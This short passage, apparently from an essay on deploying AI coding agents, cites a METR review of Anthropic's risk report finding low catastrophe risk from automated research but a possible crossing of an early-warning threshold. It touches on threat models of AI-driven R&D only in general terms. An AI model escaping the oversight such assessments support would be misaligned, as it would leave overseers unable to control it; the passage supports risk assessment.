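Limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company that relied on limited capabilities to justify running its coding agent overnight would need to repeat the assessment for each more capable version.
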